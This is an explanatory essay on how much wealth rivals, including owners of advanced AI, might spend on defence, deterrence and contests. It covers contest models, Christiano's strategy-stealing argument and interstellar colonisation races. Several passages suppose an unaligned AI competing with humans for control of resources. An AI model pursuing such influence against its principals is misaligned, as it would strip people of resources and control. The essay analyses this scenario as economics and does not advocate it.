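# Security costs in a competitive AI-driven world: how much wealth would go to defence, deterrence and contests

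## Why security spending is a loss

Any society with rivals has to divide its resources between weapons and other goods, a choice economists call "guns versus butter". Steel, labour and engineering time that go into weapons cannot also go into food, housing or medicine. A shopkeeper who pays for shutters makes the same kind of choice, and owners whose AI systems gather and defend wealth for them may one day make it on a very large scale. *Security spending* is the resources an owner uses to protect its holdings, to deter attack, or to win or seize holdings from others. The *security share* is that spending as a fraction of everything the owner has. Military budgets give a rough idea of the range, from a world average of 2.5% of GDP in 2025 to 40% in Ukraine (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2026).

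Almost nobody wants a missile or a guard for its own sake. Security spending serves owners' *final ends*, the things they want for their own sake, only by keeping other resources safe until someone can use them. If AI made the world a hundred times richer, spending 1% of that wealth on security would lead to a very different future from spending 90%, and people who have thought hard about this disagree on which end of that range to expect.

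Borrowing can hide the trade-off between defence and civilian spending for a while. Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver (2026), in *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices*, looked at large defence build-ups in 164 countries since the Second World War. A typical build-up lasted nearly three years and raised defence spending by 2.7 percentage points of GDP. Governments paid for most of it with deficits at first, and public debt rose by about 7 points of GDP within three years. Cuts and shifts elsewhere in the budget played a major role in a quarter of the build-ups, according to IMF (2026) slides on the same research, and such shifts come at the expense of social protection, health and education. Output rose almost one for one with the extra defence spending. But GDP counts a missile at its cost, just as it counts a hospital, so a rise in output that only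 matches the extra arms spending leaves people with more public debt and nothing more to consume.

### What counts, and why it is a loss

Security costs include more than armies. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as activity in which each party pays for inputs that work against the other party's, whereas inputs in ordinary production help one another, as flour and an oven do. This definition covers arming and fighting crime, as well as much litigation and lobbying, where two sides hire lawyers or lobbyists largely to cancel each other out. It also covers races, such as prospectors rushing to stake the same claim or probes racing to reach the same star. These are *contests*, rivalries in which each side's spending raises its chance of winning, or its share, and the loser can't recover what it spent.

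A theft by itself moves wealth from one owner to another without destroying any. The waste is the effort the thief puts into stealing and the money the victim spends on locks. Economists call this waste *deadweight loss*, meaning value that is used up without anyone gaining it, compared with an outcome that all sides could have had. Security spending can still be sensible for the owner who pays for it, since a lock is worth its price on a street with burglars. The spending is a loss only compared with a street where nobody steals.

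A simple contest in *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) shows why rivals don't just stop arming. Suppose two equal rivals want a prize worth 200, and each side's chance of taking all of it equals its share of the weapons the two have built. If they split the prize peacefully, each gets 100. But if neither had weapons, either could win everything with a single gun. Each side therefore does best by arming until one more unit spent on arms adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which in this example happens at 50. Each still has an even chance at the prize, worth 100 on average, but has spent 50 on arms. Together they have spent half the prize's value, and their odds are the same as if neither had armed.

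Security spending can be a loss even without fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that arms also serve as deterrents and bargaining tools, so two rivals may settle every dispute by negotiation and still spend heavily on arms. Fighting adds destruction to that expense. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate by Blomberg and Hess that conflict cost a large sample of countries an average of 8% of long-run consumption over thirty years. They compare this with the much smaller losses in textbook examples of deadweight loss, which are between 0.5% and 2.48% of GDP for taxation and at most 0.2% for trade restrictions. The 8% includes damage from war as well as the cost of arming, so it does not measure security spending alone.

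Some security spending also has civilian benefits. A sensor network that watches for intruders may also serve astronomers, and the internet and computers have roots in military research. Skaperdas and Vaidya accept that military research has such benefits but doubt that they justify the expense, because a society that wants civilian technology could pay for it directly. It makes sense to count as a security cost only what the owner would not have spent without rivals. If a sensor network costs 100 and its owner would have paid 30 for the astronomy alone, the security cost is 70. In practice, it is hard to know what the owner would have spent without rivals, so any estimate of the security share is uncertain.

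### Keeping a share of a smaller total

Much of the debate about AI and competition has been more about who ends up with how much than about how much there is to divide. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world where humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what humans want, controls 1%. He asks whether humans can hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving things that humans like.

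Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argues for "yes" on the grounds that humans can copy the unaligned AI's strategies. The *strategy-stealing assumption* ("stealing" here means copying) holds that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them similar influence. If the unaligned AI would make money from an investment, for example, an AI that works for humans can make the same investment and give them the proceeds.

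The influence has to be *flexible*, by which Christiano means that humans can decide later what to do with it. An AI that wants only paperclips already knows what it will do with a galaxy. Humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need to gather resources that keep their options open, such as energy and raw materials. Fuel burned in a race does not count, because it can't be used for anything else later.

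The arithmetic behind the 99% comes from a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a game where a hundred players divide a pie under rules that treat them all alike, one player acts for the unaligned AI and the other ninety-nine act for humans. If the ninety-nine each adopt the AI player's policy, then by symmetry every player expects the same share, so the AI can expect 1% of the pie and humans 99%. This requires the majority to know the minority's policy well enough to copy it, which Taylor treats as a real difficulty. More important for the present question, the theorem doesn't account for wealth lost in the competition. Shares in a unit-sum game add up to one by definition, so if the players destroy half the pie while competing for it, the shares of what remains still add up to one.

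Suppose both sides spend half of their wealth on security. Humans still hold 99% of what is left, which is 49.5% of the original total. The AI holds 0.5%, and the other 50% has gone on weapons, guards and races. Humans have kept their share relative to the AI but lost half their wealth. Copying spreads this spending, because if ninety-nine human groups each imitate an arming strategy, all ninety-nine pay for arms.

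An estimate that half of wealth goes to security is probably too pessimistic for a united majority facing one small rival. Christiano points out that a large coalition of humans can stop a minority from doing harm without copying it. If humans only matched the AI's spending, they would spend 0.5% of the total and have 98.5% left. But humans are not a single owner, and states and companies that distrust each other could spend half their wealth on security against one another even if there were no unaligned AI.

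Christiano addresses the problem of a shrinking total separately from the strategy-stealing assumption. He expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise there would be changes that every group would prefer, but he adds that this is not obvious because bargaining can fail. If outcomes stay inefficient, having 99% of the influence does not mean getting 99% of what the universe could have provided. Christiano considers the strategy-stealing assumption itself not really true but close enough to act on, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

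### Waste that agreement could cure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025), argues that discussions of competition too often confuse the problem of a shrinking total with that of an unfair division. Carlsmith uses the term "negative-sum dynamics" for competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. An agreement would solve the problem, and every participant has a reason to want one, though Carlsmith grants that reaching it is hard.

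Competition can also favour some values over others even when it wastes nothing. An owner who refuses to lie or cheat may lose ground to one who does both freely. An owner who wants to save resources for later may lose ground to a rival with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, who wants to expand and consume for its own sake. Carlsmith counts these cases as failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, because the losing side could copy the winning strategy only by giving up what it cares about.

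The 99-to-1 world shows why agreement can recover wealth lost to arming but not wealth that has shifted from humans to the AI. If arming has cut humans to 49.5 and the AI to 0.5, a treaty that restored 99 and 1 would double what each has, so both should sign. But if the total stays at 100 while humans fall to 90 and the AI rises to 10, a treaty could return the nine points to humans only by taking them from the AI, which has no reason to consent.

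Most security spending looks like waste that rivals could, in principle, avoid by agreement. The exception is when a rival likes building weapons. That rival would lose something it values by disarming, so an arms race with it may have no way out that both sides prefer. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination will prevent many negative-sum dynamics and is more worried about competition between values. Whether that optimism is justified depends partly on how much coordination could save, which depends on how the share of wealth spent on security changes as wealth grows.

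### How the share can change as wealth grows

Suppose an owner with wealth of 100 spends 10 on security, and the wealth then grows to 10,000. The security bill could stay fixed, if one good wall protected a large estate as well as a small one. It could also grow in proportion to wealth, or faster than wealth, perhaps because a richer target attracts more determined attackers. Economists describe such relations with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which spending rises when wealth rises by 1%. A fixed cost has an elasticity of zero and a proportional cost an elasticity of one. With elasticity *e*, the bill in this example is 10 × (wealth ÷ 100)^*e*.

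| Security cost | Bill at wealth 100 | Bill at wealth 10,000 | Security share at 10,000 | Left for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (elasticity 0) | 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 9,990 |
| Proportional (elasticity 1) | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 9,000 |
| Faster than wealth (elasticity 1.2) | 10 | about 2,512 | about 25% | about 7,488 |

Even in the worst row, the owner ends up far better off, with about 7,488 left to use, up from 90. Prosperity can therefore rise for a time even as the share spent on security grows. But at an elasticity of 1.2, which sounds close to proportional, the owner spends about 25 times its original fortune on security. If the pattern continued, the share would double each time wealth grew 32-fold and would reach 100% at a wealth of 10 million. No owner can spend more than it has, so the elasticity cannot stay above one indefinitely as wealth grows.

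Security spending can grow while its share falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, the owner in the example would spend ten times as much on security as before, but the share would drop from 10% to 1%.

Security costs also depend on whose wealth is growing. If an owner gets rich while the local burglars stay poor, those costs may well stay roughly fixed. If rivals grow rich at the same pace, they can spend more on attacks, and the owner's existing defences may no longer be enough. A world in which many owners have capable AI would look more like the second case, so one person's experience of getting richer is a poor guide to it.

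### Where the views divide

There are five main views of how large the loss would be. Economists who model conflict as a contest often conclude that arms budgets would grow in proportion to wealth, so the share spent on security would stay the same. A more pessimistic view is that owners racing to claim new territory, above all in space, could use up most of what they hoped to gain. Others expect defence to become so much cheaper than attack that a little spending will protect almost any fortune. Some think that contests would be expensive, but that advanced agents will foresee the waste and avoid most of it by bargaining. Others doubt that such bargains can last among rivals with no common authority over them, and conclude that only such an authority, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, would end the spending.

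Evidence can help decide between these views. It bears on whether richer owners choose to spend a larger share on safety, whether attack or defence gains more from further investment, and how much societies have spent on security as they grew richer. It is harder to know whether rivals with advanced AI could make binding promises, or whether these costs would fall as heavily on AI systems with other goals as on the humans they compete with.

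## The view that security takes a constant share of wealth

Economists who expect security to take a constant share of wealth derive that result from a small model of rivals who can either produce goods or take them. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth observed that a self-interested person may act with the consent of others, which he called "contract", or without it, which he called "war". He pursued only contract, and Skaperdas, in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, complains that later economists did not even mention the omission. In 1954 Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and seizing because he thought it mattered for economic development. Garfinkel and Skaperdas believe he was the first economist to do so, but his colleagues ignored the work.

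Interest revived through two lines of work. From 1967 Gordon Tullock studied what became known as *rent-seeking*, the effort people spend on winning a prize that exists anyway, such as a monopoly licence or a subsidy. In the late 1980s Jack Hirshleifer brought production back into the analysis, so that anything a side spent on fighting was no longer available for making the goods it was fighting over. Stergios Skaperdas, Michelle Garfinkel and others built on Hirshleifer's version, and the constant share comes from this second line of work.

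### The basic model

Imagine two equal sides with no court or police above them. Each has resources R, a bundle of labour, land and machines. Each puts F of this into arms and turns the remaining R − F into consumer goods, one for one. Neither side's goods are safe, so everything the two produce goes into a single pool of 2R − F₁ − F₂, and arms decide who gets it. Side 1's chance of taking the whole pool is

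F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

This is a *contest success function*, the formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning. If neither side minds risk, the result can also be read as side 1's share of the pool when the two settle without fighting.

The exponent m, called *decisiveness*, measures how strongly an advantage in spending affects the result. A side with twice its rival's arms wins 59% of the time when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 80% when m is 2, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as m grows without limit. Skaperdas (2005) suggests in *Anarchy* that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

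Now suppose both sides hold F in arms and side 1 considers adding one more unit. The extra unit raises its chance of winning by m/4F, and the pool is worth 2(R − F). But that unit no longer produces anything, and side 1 could have expected to keep half of what it produced. Side 1 stops arming when the gain equals the loss:

(m / 4F) × 2(R − F) = 1/2

Rearranging gives the security share:

F / R = m / (1 + m)

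The two sides spend half of everything on arms when m is 1, and two thirds when m is 2.

R no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the share is the same for rich rivals as for poor ones. If each side has 100 units of resources and m is 1, both spend 50 on arms and the pool is 100. One more gun would add half a percentage point to a side's chance of winning, worth half a unit of goods, which is what the side would lose by producing less. If each side has 10,000 units, both spend 5,000. The pool is a hundred times more valuable, but one more gun adds only a hundredth as much to the chance of winning, so the two changes cancel. Each side can now expect 5,000 units of goods instead of 50, but still spends half its resources on arms.

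Better technology doesn't lower the share either. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's fuller version, each side turns resources into goods at its own rate of productivity. If that rate rises a hundredfold for both, the pool is worth a hundred times as much, but each unit of resources moved into arms also means giving up a hundred times as many goods, so neither side has a reason to change its plans. Weapons that take fewer resources to make don't change the share if both sides get them, because the ratio of the arsenals stays the same. So if AI made it far easier to produce food, manufactured goods and weapons, living standards would rise but the fraction of resources going to arms would not fall.

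The sides do not have to be equally rich for the share to stay constant. In Hirshleifer's original model, as Caruso describes it in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, each side spends a quarter of their combined resources on arms when m is 1, so together they spend half. This holds as long as neither side has more than three times as much as the other.

### More rivals, and prizes of a fixed size

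Additional rivals push the share up. With N equal sides, each can expect to keep only 1/N of what it produces, so it gives up little by producing less. Balancing gain and loss as before gives

F / R = m(N − 1) / (1 + m(N − 1))

This matches the total that *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) derives for any number of equal sides. At m = 1, ten sides spend 90% of their resources on arms. If each starts with 100 units of resources, together they produce 100 units of goods, as much as one side could produce alone if it faced no threat.

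That figure assumes all ten powers fight alone. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that total conflict tends to be lower when rivals form groups, even though the members of a group then quarrel over what they win. The figure for ten powers in two alliances would probably be between 50% and 90% at this level of decisiveness.

Tullock's contests differ in that the prize, V, comes from outside and nobody's own production is at risk. Two firms might lobby for the same licence, for example. Each rival pays for its effort out of its own pocket, so an extra unit of effort costs it exactly one unit. Total spending by N equal rivals then comes to

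mV(N − 1) / N

Writers on rent-seeking often call the exponent r instead of m, and they call the loss *rent dissipation* because the rivals use up the prize trying to win it. In the earlier example, two rivals each spent 50 on a prize worth 200, which is the result this formula gives when m = 1.

The formula works only when m is at most N/(N − 1), which is 2 for two rivals, about 1.11 for ten and close to 1 for many. At that limit, total spending equals the whole prize. Above it, the formula would have each rival spend more than it could expect to win, so any of them would do better to spend nothing. Hausken treats total spending as equal to the prize at and above the limit. The production model has no such limit because each side can spend only what it has and always expects something back.

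| Decisiveness (m) | Two sides, all output contested: arms as share of resources | Ten sides, all output contested | Two rivals, fixed prize: spending as share of prize | Ten rivals, fixed prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% | 100% | above the limit |

At m = 1 the percentages in the two models are identical, but in Tullock's model they are percentages of the prize, which may be a tiny part of what the rivals own. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* cover the case of two nations that can't spend more than they have. For a prize of 200, each would like to spend 50. Nations with 50 or less spend everything they have. A nation with 100 spends half its wealth, and one with 10,000 spends half of one per cent. So if rivals fight over a single mineral deposit of fixed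 value, growth will make their spending on the contest a negligible share of their wealth. The share stays constant only if the prize grows as fast as their wealth.

### Leads measured as ratios and as differences

In the ratio formula, 110 tanks against 100 give the same odds as 1,100 against 1,000. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the odds could depend on the size of the gap instead, so that 110 against 100 would be equivalent to 1,010 against 1,000. Side 1's chance of winning is then

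1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

where e is the constant 2.718… and k is the sensitivity of the result to the gap. A lead of 1/k units raises a side's chance from 50% to 73%.

The production model behaves very differently with this formula in it. When the sides are level, one more unit of arms raises side 1's chance by k/4, however large the two arsenals already are. The purchase is worthwhile as long as k/4 times the pool exceeds the half unit of goods that side 1 gives up. Since the pool is 2(R − F), arming stops only when

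R − F = 1/k

Each side therefore keeps 1/k for production, whatever its wealth. With k = 0.04, one of the values in Hirshleifer's examples, that is 25 units. Sides with 25 or less don't arm. Sides with 100 spend 75% on arms, and sides with 10,000 spend 99.75%. Every unit above 25 goes to arms, so people consume no more at 10,000 than at 25. They can gain only from higher productivity, which lets the same 25 units of resources yield more goods. Additional rivals leave even less for production, since each of N sides keeps only 1/(k(N − 1)). For ten sides, that is less than 3 units each.

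Hirshleifer liked the difference form because it allowed for peace. In the ratio formula, an unarmed side loses everything to a rival with any arms at all, so neither mutual disarmament nor surrender can be stable, though both sometimes happen. In the difference formula, an unarmed side keeps something, which makes sense if the victor finds it hard to track down and carry off all the spoils. With k at 0.04 and a fixed prize of 100, neither of two equal rivals gains by arming first, and each can keep half. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that values it more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing and keeps about 7% of the prize.

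Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an ideal battlefield, with open ground, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He thought the difference form suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. He also argued that extra troops help most when two armies are nearly equal, which fits the difference form better. He cited curves that Trevor Dupuy had drawn from fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. These curves support Hirshleifer on the shape of the odds near equality. But the security share of a very rich world depends on whether a lead of a given size is still worth as much when both armies are a hundred times larger, which the curves can't show.

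The answer depends on the units used to measure a military edge. Decisiveness, m, is a pure number, so its value is the same whether one counts arms in tanks or in dollars. But k is an amount per tank or per dollar, so 1/k is a quantity of resources. Holding k at 0.04 while wealth grows from 100 to 10,000 assumes that a lead of 25 units is as decisive between arsenals of thousands as between arsenals of dozens. This could be true of some weapons. If each interceptor stops exactly one missile, ten more missiles than interceptors mean ten hits, whatever the size of the arsenals. But ten hits would destroy a much smaller fraction of a civilisation that had grown a hundredfold.

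Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe how the two formulas can come from different kinds of luck. Suppose a side's performance in battle is its arms plus a random amount, and the side with the higher total wins. If the random amounts follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the odds take the difference form. Suppose instead that luck multiplies a side's arms, so a good day adds 20% to its strength rather than 20 tanks. With a suitable distribution of luck, the odds then take the ratio form, and m is higher when luck varies less.

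Bad weather or a broken code can affect a whole army, so the effect of luck probably grows with the army's size. If it grows in proportion to wealth, k falls by the same factor. A hundredfold rise in wealth then lowers k from 0.04 to 0.0004 and raises the amount left for production from 25 to 2,500, so the arms share stays at 75%. The difference form here gives the same constant share as the ratio form.

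But luck might grow more slowly. If the drones in a swarm fail independently, good and bad accidents mostly cancel out, and the total effect of luck grows only with the square root of the swarm's size. A hundredfold rise in wealth would then cut k only tenfold, and the arms share would rise from 75% to 97.5%. If k instead fell faster than wealth rose, the share would shrink and rivals would eventually stop arming.

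Obstacles of a fixed size also break the proportional link between wealth and security spending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss contests that can end in a draw, as if nature were a third party with a constant stock of arms. In a simple version, the chance of a draw is 1/(1 + F₁ + F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' arms. That chance is a third when each side has one unit of arms, but less than 1% when each has 100. A mountain range that keeps two poor kingdoms apart may therefore do little to separate them once they are rich.

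As of 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions for armed conflict, so the choice between them rested on judgement. The ratio form is popular largely because it is easy to work with. It still seems the better guess over a very large range of wealth, because it's hard to see why a fixed number of tanks should matter as much to a very large power as to a very small one.

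### When anarchy breaks down

Security's share of wealth can stay constant only while the rivalry lasts. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) uses "anarchy" for any situation where rivals take and defend resources with no authority over them, such as struggles between nations over resources, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, and animals defending territories. Hirshleifer saw anarchy as a fragile form of order, in which each contestant settles on a balance between producing and fighting. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and only if each contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

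Decisiveness, m, matters a great deal when sides fight over the resources themselves, such as land, and not only over what those resources produce. Suppose one side holds 60% of the land and the other 40%, and both put the same fraction into arms. The ratio of their arsenals is 1.5 to 1, so by the ratio formula, the ratio of their land after a round of fighting will be 1.5^m to 1. If m is below 1, each round brings the two sides closer to equality. With m at 0.5, for example, the first round reduces the ratio to 1.22. If m is above 1, the larger side's lead grows with each round. With m at 2, the ratio rises to 2.25, then to about 5, then to about 26, until one side holds nearly everything.

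Below that line the rivalry can last, but it may take a larger share of resources than the basic model suggests, because land won today supports a larger army later. In the long-run balance, the ratio of the two sides' land equals the ratio of the fractions they spend on arms, raised to the power m/(1 − m). If each side chooses the fraction that leaves it best off in that balance, two equal sides each spend m/(2 − m) of their resources on arms. At m = 0.5 this is a third, the same as in the basic model. At m = 0.9 it is 82%, compared with 47% in the basic model, and it approaches 100% as m approaches 1. This share does not depend on R either, so greater wealth does not reduce it.

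Hirshleifer's result limits what we can infer from the table above about the long run. If land is at stake and m is 2, the two sides won't keep spending two thirds of their wealth on arms for ever, because one of them will win. But his condition on income also implies that, if the minimum needed for survival stays roughly fixed, contestants who grow richer can waste a larger fraction of their income and still survive. Rich rivals could therefore continue indefinitely an arms race that poor ones would not survive.

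In *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, Powell and Stringham (2009) read Hirshleifer as expecting anarchy to end either in the waste of all resources or in a state, and they survey several replies. Grossman, Kim and Mendoza (2001) assumed that nobody could seize another contestant's time and effort, and found that anarchy could then survive even without strongly diminishing returns to fighting. Hausken (2006) modelled each side as a group of individuals who would rather leave the fighting to their comrades. This free riding keeps a group from putting all its resources into fighting, so some production always survives.

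Both replies depend on facts about people that may not hold for AI. It is hard to steal a person's effort, but someone who captured a data centre might be able to put its machines to work for themselves. AI systems that all share one goal would also have less reason than human soldiers to leave the fighting to others. In an economy run by such systems, Hirshleifer's original version might be more accurate than it is for humans.

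### Which assumption carries the conclusion

The basic model leaves out negotiation. Each side chooses its own arsenal, taking its rival's as given. If both could bind themselves to disarm, they would save everything they spend on arms. An agreement only to avoid fighting would save much less, because its terms would still depend on who has more arms. Negotiation could therefore lower the share of wealth spent on security a great deal or only a little. It would make that share fall as wealth grows only if richer rivals found it easier to limit their arsenals, and the model gives no reason to expect that.

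The model also covers only one period, but real rivals meet repeatedly. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose in successive periods how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting military competition, but only up to a point that he calls the "war constraint". Repetition can also intensify conflict. Skaperdas argues that this may happen when rivals care more about the future, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that a victory today can improve the winner's position for years, whereas a series of short-term settlements does not.

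The losses also compound when arming takes resources away from investment. Suppose an economy would grow by 4% a year in safety but grows by only 2% because of what it spends on arms. After a century, the safe economy would be about 50 times its original size and the armed one about 7 times. So even if the share of wealth spent on security stays constant, the loss relative to the safe economy can keep growing. But neither repetition nor compounding gives a reason for the share itself to fall as wealth rises.

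Most of the weight rests on the assumption that all output is open to seizure. Suppose instead that rivals can seize only a fraction s of what each side produces. At m = 1, the calculation then gives

F / R = s(N − 1) / N

If everything is exposed, two sides spend 50% of their wealth, as before. If a tenth is exposed, two sides spend 5% and ten sides spend 9%. As long as the exposed share, s, stays the same while wealth grows, the share spent on security is constant, though it may be small. If the exposed amount stays fixed while total wealth grows, as with Tullock's fixed prize, s shrinks and so does the share spent. The ratio formula can explain why wealth alone makes no difference at a given s, but economists who predict a constant share have to assume, without support from the formula, that exposure will grow in proportion to wealth.

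Today's military budgets suggest that exposure is far from total. The world spends about 2.5% of GDP on its armed forces. If two equal sides with everything at stake spent that little, m would have to be about 0.026. A side with ten times its rival's arms would then win only 51.5% of the time, which is hard to believe of almost any war. With m at 1, two equal sides would spend 2.5% if about 5% of their output were exposed. But treaties and habits of restraint could also be holding budgets below what the model predicts, so we can't tell from budgets alone how much of the world's wealth is exposed.

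## The view that races for new territory consume most of it

An owner can build a wall around a factory, but an empty star system has no owner to defend it and goes to whoever gets there first. Rivals who start from one solar system own almost nothing compared with the many billions of stars in our galaxy alone. If races for territory are as wasteful as Tullock's contests can be, they could use up most of the resources that anyone will ever reach.

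### A race that selects for speed

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled such a race. Settlers travel between "oases", such as stars, in craft he calls seeds. A seed lands, builds an economy out of local materials and eventually launches its own seeds towards oases farther out. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, because he doubts that anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star system against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

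The model works even if the settlers aren't greedy. They can start with all kinds of aims, as long as colonies are free to act on those aims and pass them on. Some will linger at each oasis and others will hurry on. After enough generations, the only colonists at the outer edge are those whose ancestors kept up the highest average speed they could sustain.

Colonists at the edge have no resources left over if they keep up that speed. Suppose a colony can launch two million seeds and one seed in a million survives the trip. Each colony then starts two more on average, and the population at the edge doubles with every step. But colonists there could launch earlier, with only one million seeds, and still replace themselves. Those that did would pull ahead and become the new edge. The same reasoning applies whenever colonies start more than one successor each, so at the edge they start exactly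 one on average. The colonists put all their growth into moving forward, much as rivals for a monopoly licence can spend its whole value on trying to win it.

Colonies would also pay a great deal for sturdier seeds. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives a long trip with constant danger. One in a million then survives each half. A seed that faces half the danger per light year runs the same risk over the whole trip as a plain seed does over half of it, so one in a million survives. That is a million times the plain seed's survival rate, so a colony would pay up to a million times as much for the sturdier seed.

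Even so, the race doesn't consume everything. Colonists who must keep up with the leading edge have no use for material that takes a long time to exploit. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". He suggests that alien colonists could have passed our part of the galaxy long ago without our noticing, even though a search of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found nothing that blocked as much as 1% of any star's light. Slower settlers could follow and use what the racers left. A second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79% of the speed of the first, would cover about half the volume in the same time.

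Hanson never estimates what fraction of the matter around a star the colonists would use up. His equations would hold whether they used nearly all of it or a millionth.

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson described how such colonists might live a million years from now. They would spend almost nothing on luxuries and wouldn't care what became of an oasis once their seeds had left. He thought there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, so the essay is more a scenario than a forecast.

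Most settled space eventually lies far behind the frontier, so the size of the loss depends largely on what happens there. If every colony put everything into the race, the region behind it would hold failed seeds, abandoned colonies and whatever was too slow to burn. But Hanson points out that colonists can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of their resources to people who leave the race and stay put. These people can develop an oasis, then send seeds to deserted ones nearby until life fills almost the whole region. Selection works against leaving anyone behind, but only weakly. Hanson assumes, however, that the first settlers at an oasis can hold it against later arrivals with few resources.

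So even by Hanson's account, racers may consume only the resources they can use quickly and leave the rest to people with time to use it. The loss could be small or enormous, depending on how much of a star system racers can convert into speed and how much speed they gain from it.

### What extra speed costs

Relativity increases the energy needed to reach high speeds. The table gives a probe's kinetic energy as a multiple of its *rest energy*, the energy its mass would release if fully converted. Speeds are fractions of *c*, the speed of light.

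| Speed | Kinetic energy ÷ rest energy | Years to travel a million light years | Energy compared with the row above | Years saved compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 1,111,000 | – | – |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 1,010,000 | 4.7 times | 101,000 |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,001,000 | 3.5 times | about 9,000 |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 1,000,100 | 3.3 times | about 900 |

Each extra nine in the speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed, takes more than three times as much energy as the last and saves about a tenth as much time. A settler with no rivals would soon stop using energy to go faster, but a racer might not, because arriving one year before a rival wins an empty star system just as surely as arriving 9,000 years before. In the contest formula, this means decisiveness is very high. The poor returns to speed therefore can't end the race alone, but the waste would still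 be small if there were a natural top speed that racers could reach with few resources.

In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) worked out what such a race would demand of technologically mature civilisations. Dust limits a probe's speed because even a small grain releases a great deal of energy when a fast probe hits it. Interstellar gas also limits speed because it strikes the probe like a beam of radiation. By Sandberg's estimate, this radiation would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, while a metre-long rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre could reach about 0.99995c. Heavier probes with more shielding could raise the dust limit, but other effects would eventually cap their speed.

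Reaching such speeds would take only a tiny part of a solar system's mass. The largest payload Sandberg mentions is 500 tonnes. By his formulas, sending it to another star at 0.999c and stopping it there would use up about a thousand times its own mass, mostly to carry and launch the braking fuel. Doing the same for ten billion stars would take about 1/14,000 of the Moon's mass. Sandberg calculates that one solar system's mass would be enough to send 5,400 tonnes of probes at about 0.96c to every star in the reachable universe, which he puts at roughly 10²² stars.

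These figures assume that engineers can turn matter entirely into energy, which nobody knows how to do on this scale. A fusion rocket would need fuel weighing about a hundred times its payload to brake from half the speed of light, and tens of trillions of times its payload to brake from 99.9% of the speed of light. Racers with poorer engines would probably have to accept a lower top speed, unless they found some way to brake without fuel.

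Sandberg also considered two groups racing from the same starting point. If each knows what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything by sending the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The poorer group's best hope is to surprise the richer one, perhaps by launching in secret or by concentrating on a few targets. Neither has much reason to launch before its technology matures, because over a billion light years, a probe faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay.

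Gathering resources before racing can also help a group arrive sooner. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if the rival settles nearby stars first and uses their energy for the long trip, it can arrive after 214 years. For this to work, it has to gather for between 7 and 40 years. This kind of investment adds to the resources that settlers control, so not everything they put into expansion is waste.

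Sandberg concludes that settling space on a large scale need not waste significant resources. He makes an exception for rivals who have both reached the top speed. Neither can then gain by going faster, but each can still improve its chance of winning the same star by sending more probes. Such rivals could use up any amount of resources on probes.

### Racing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-run future, argued in 2012 that colonists who want something besides speed would compete almost as well as colonists who want only speed. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman pointed out that the Eudaimonians can behave just like the Locusts until they reach the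 most distant galaxies, and only then start devoting resources to welfare.

The Eudaimonians' one handicap is that their probes must carry instructions for what to do after the race. Any such probe already needs engines, shields, an AI system and a vast store of technical knowledge, so the instructions add almost nothing to its mass. Shulman thought they might slow it by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days' travel. Luck, such as the spacing of stars or a collision on the way, would matter far more.

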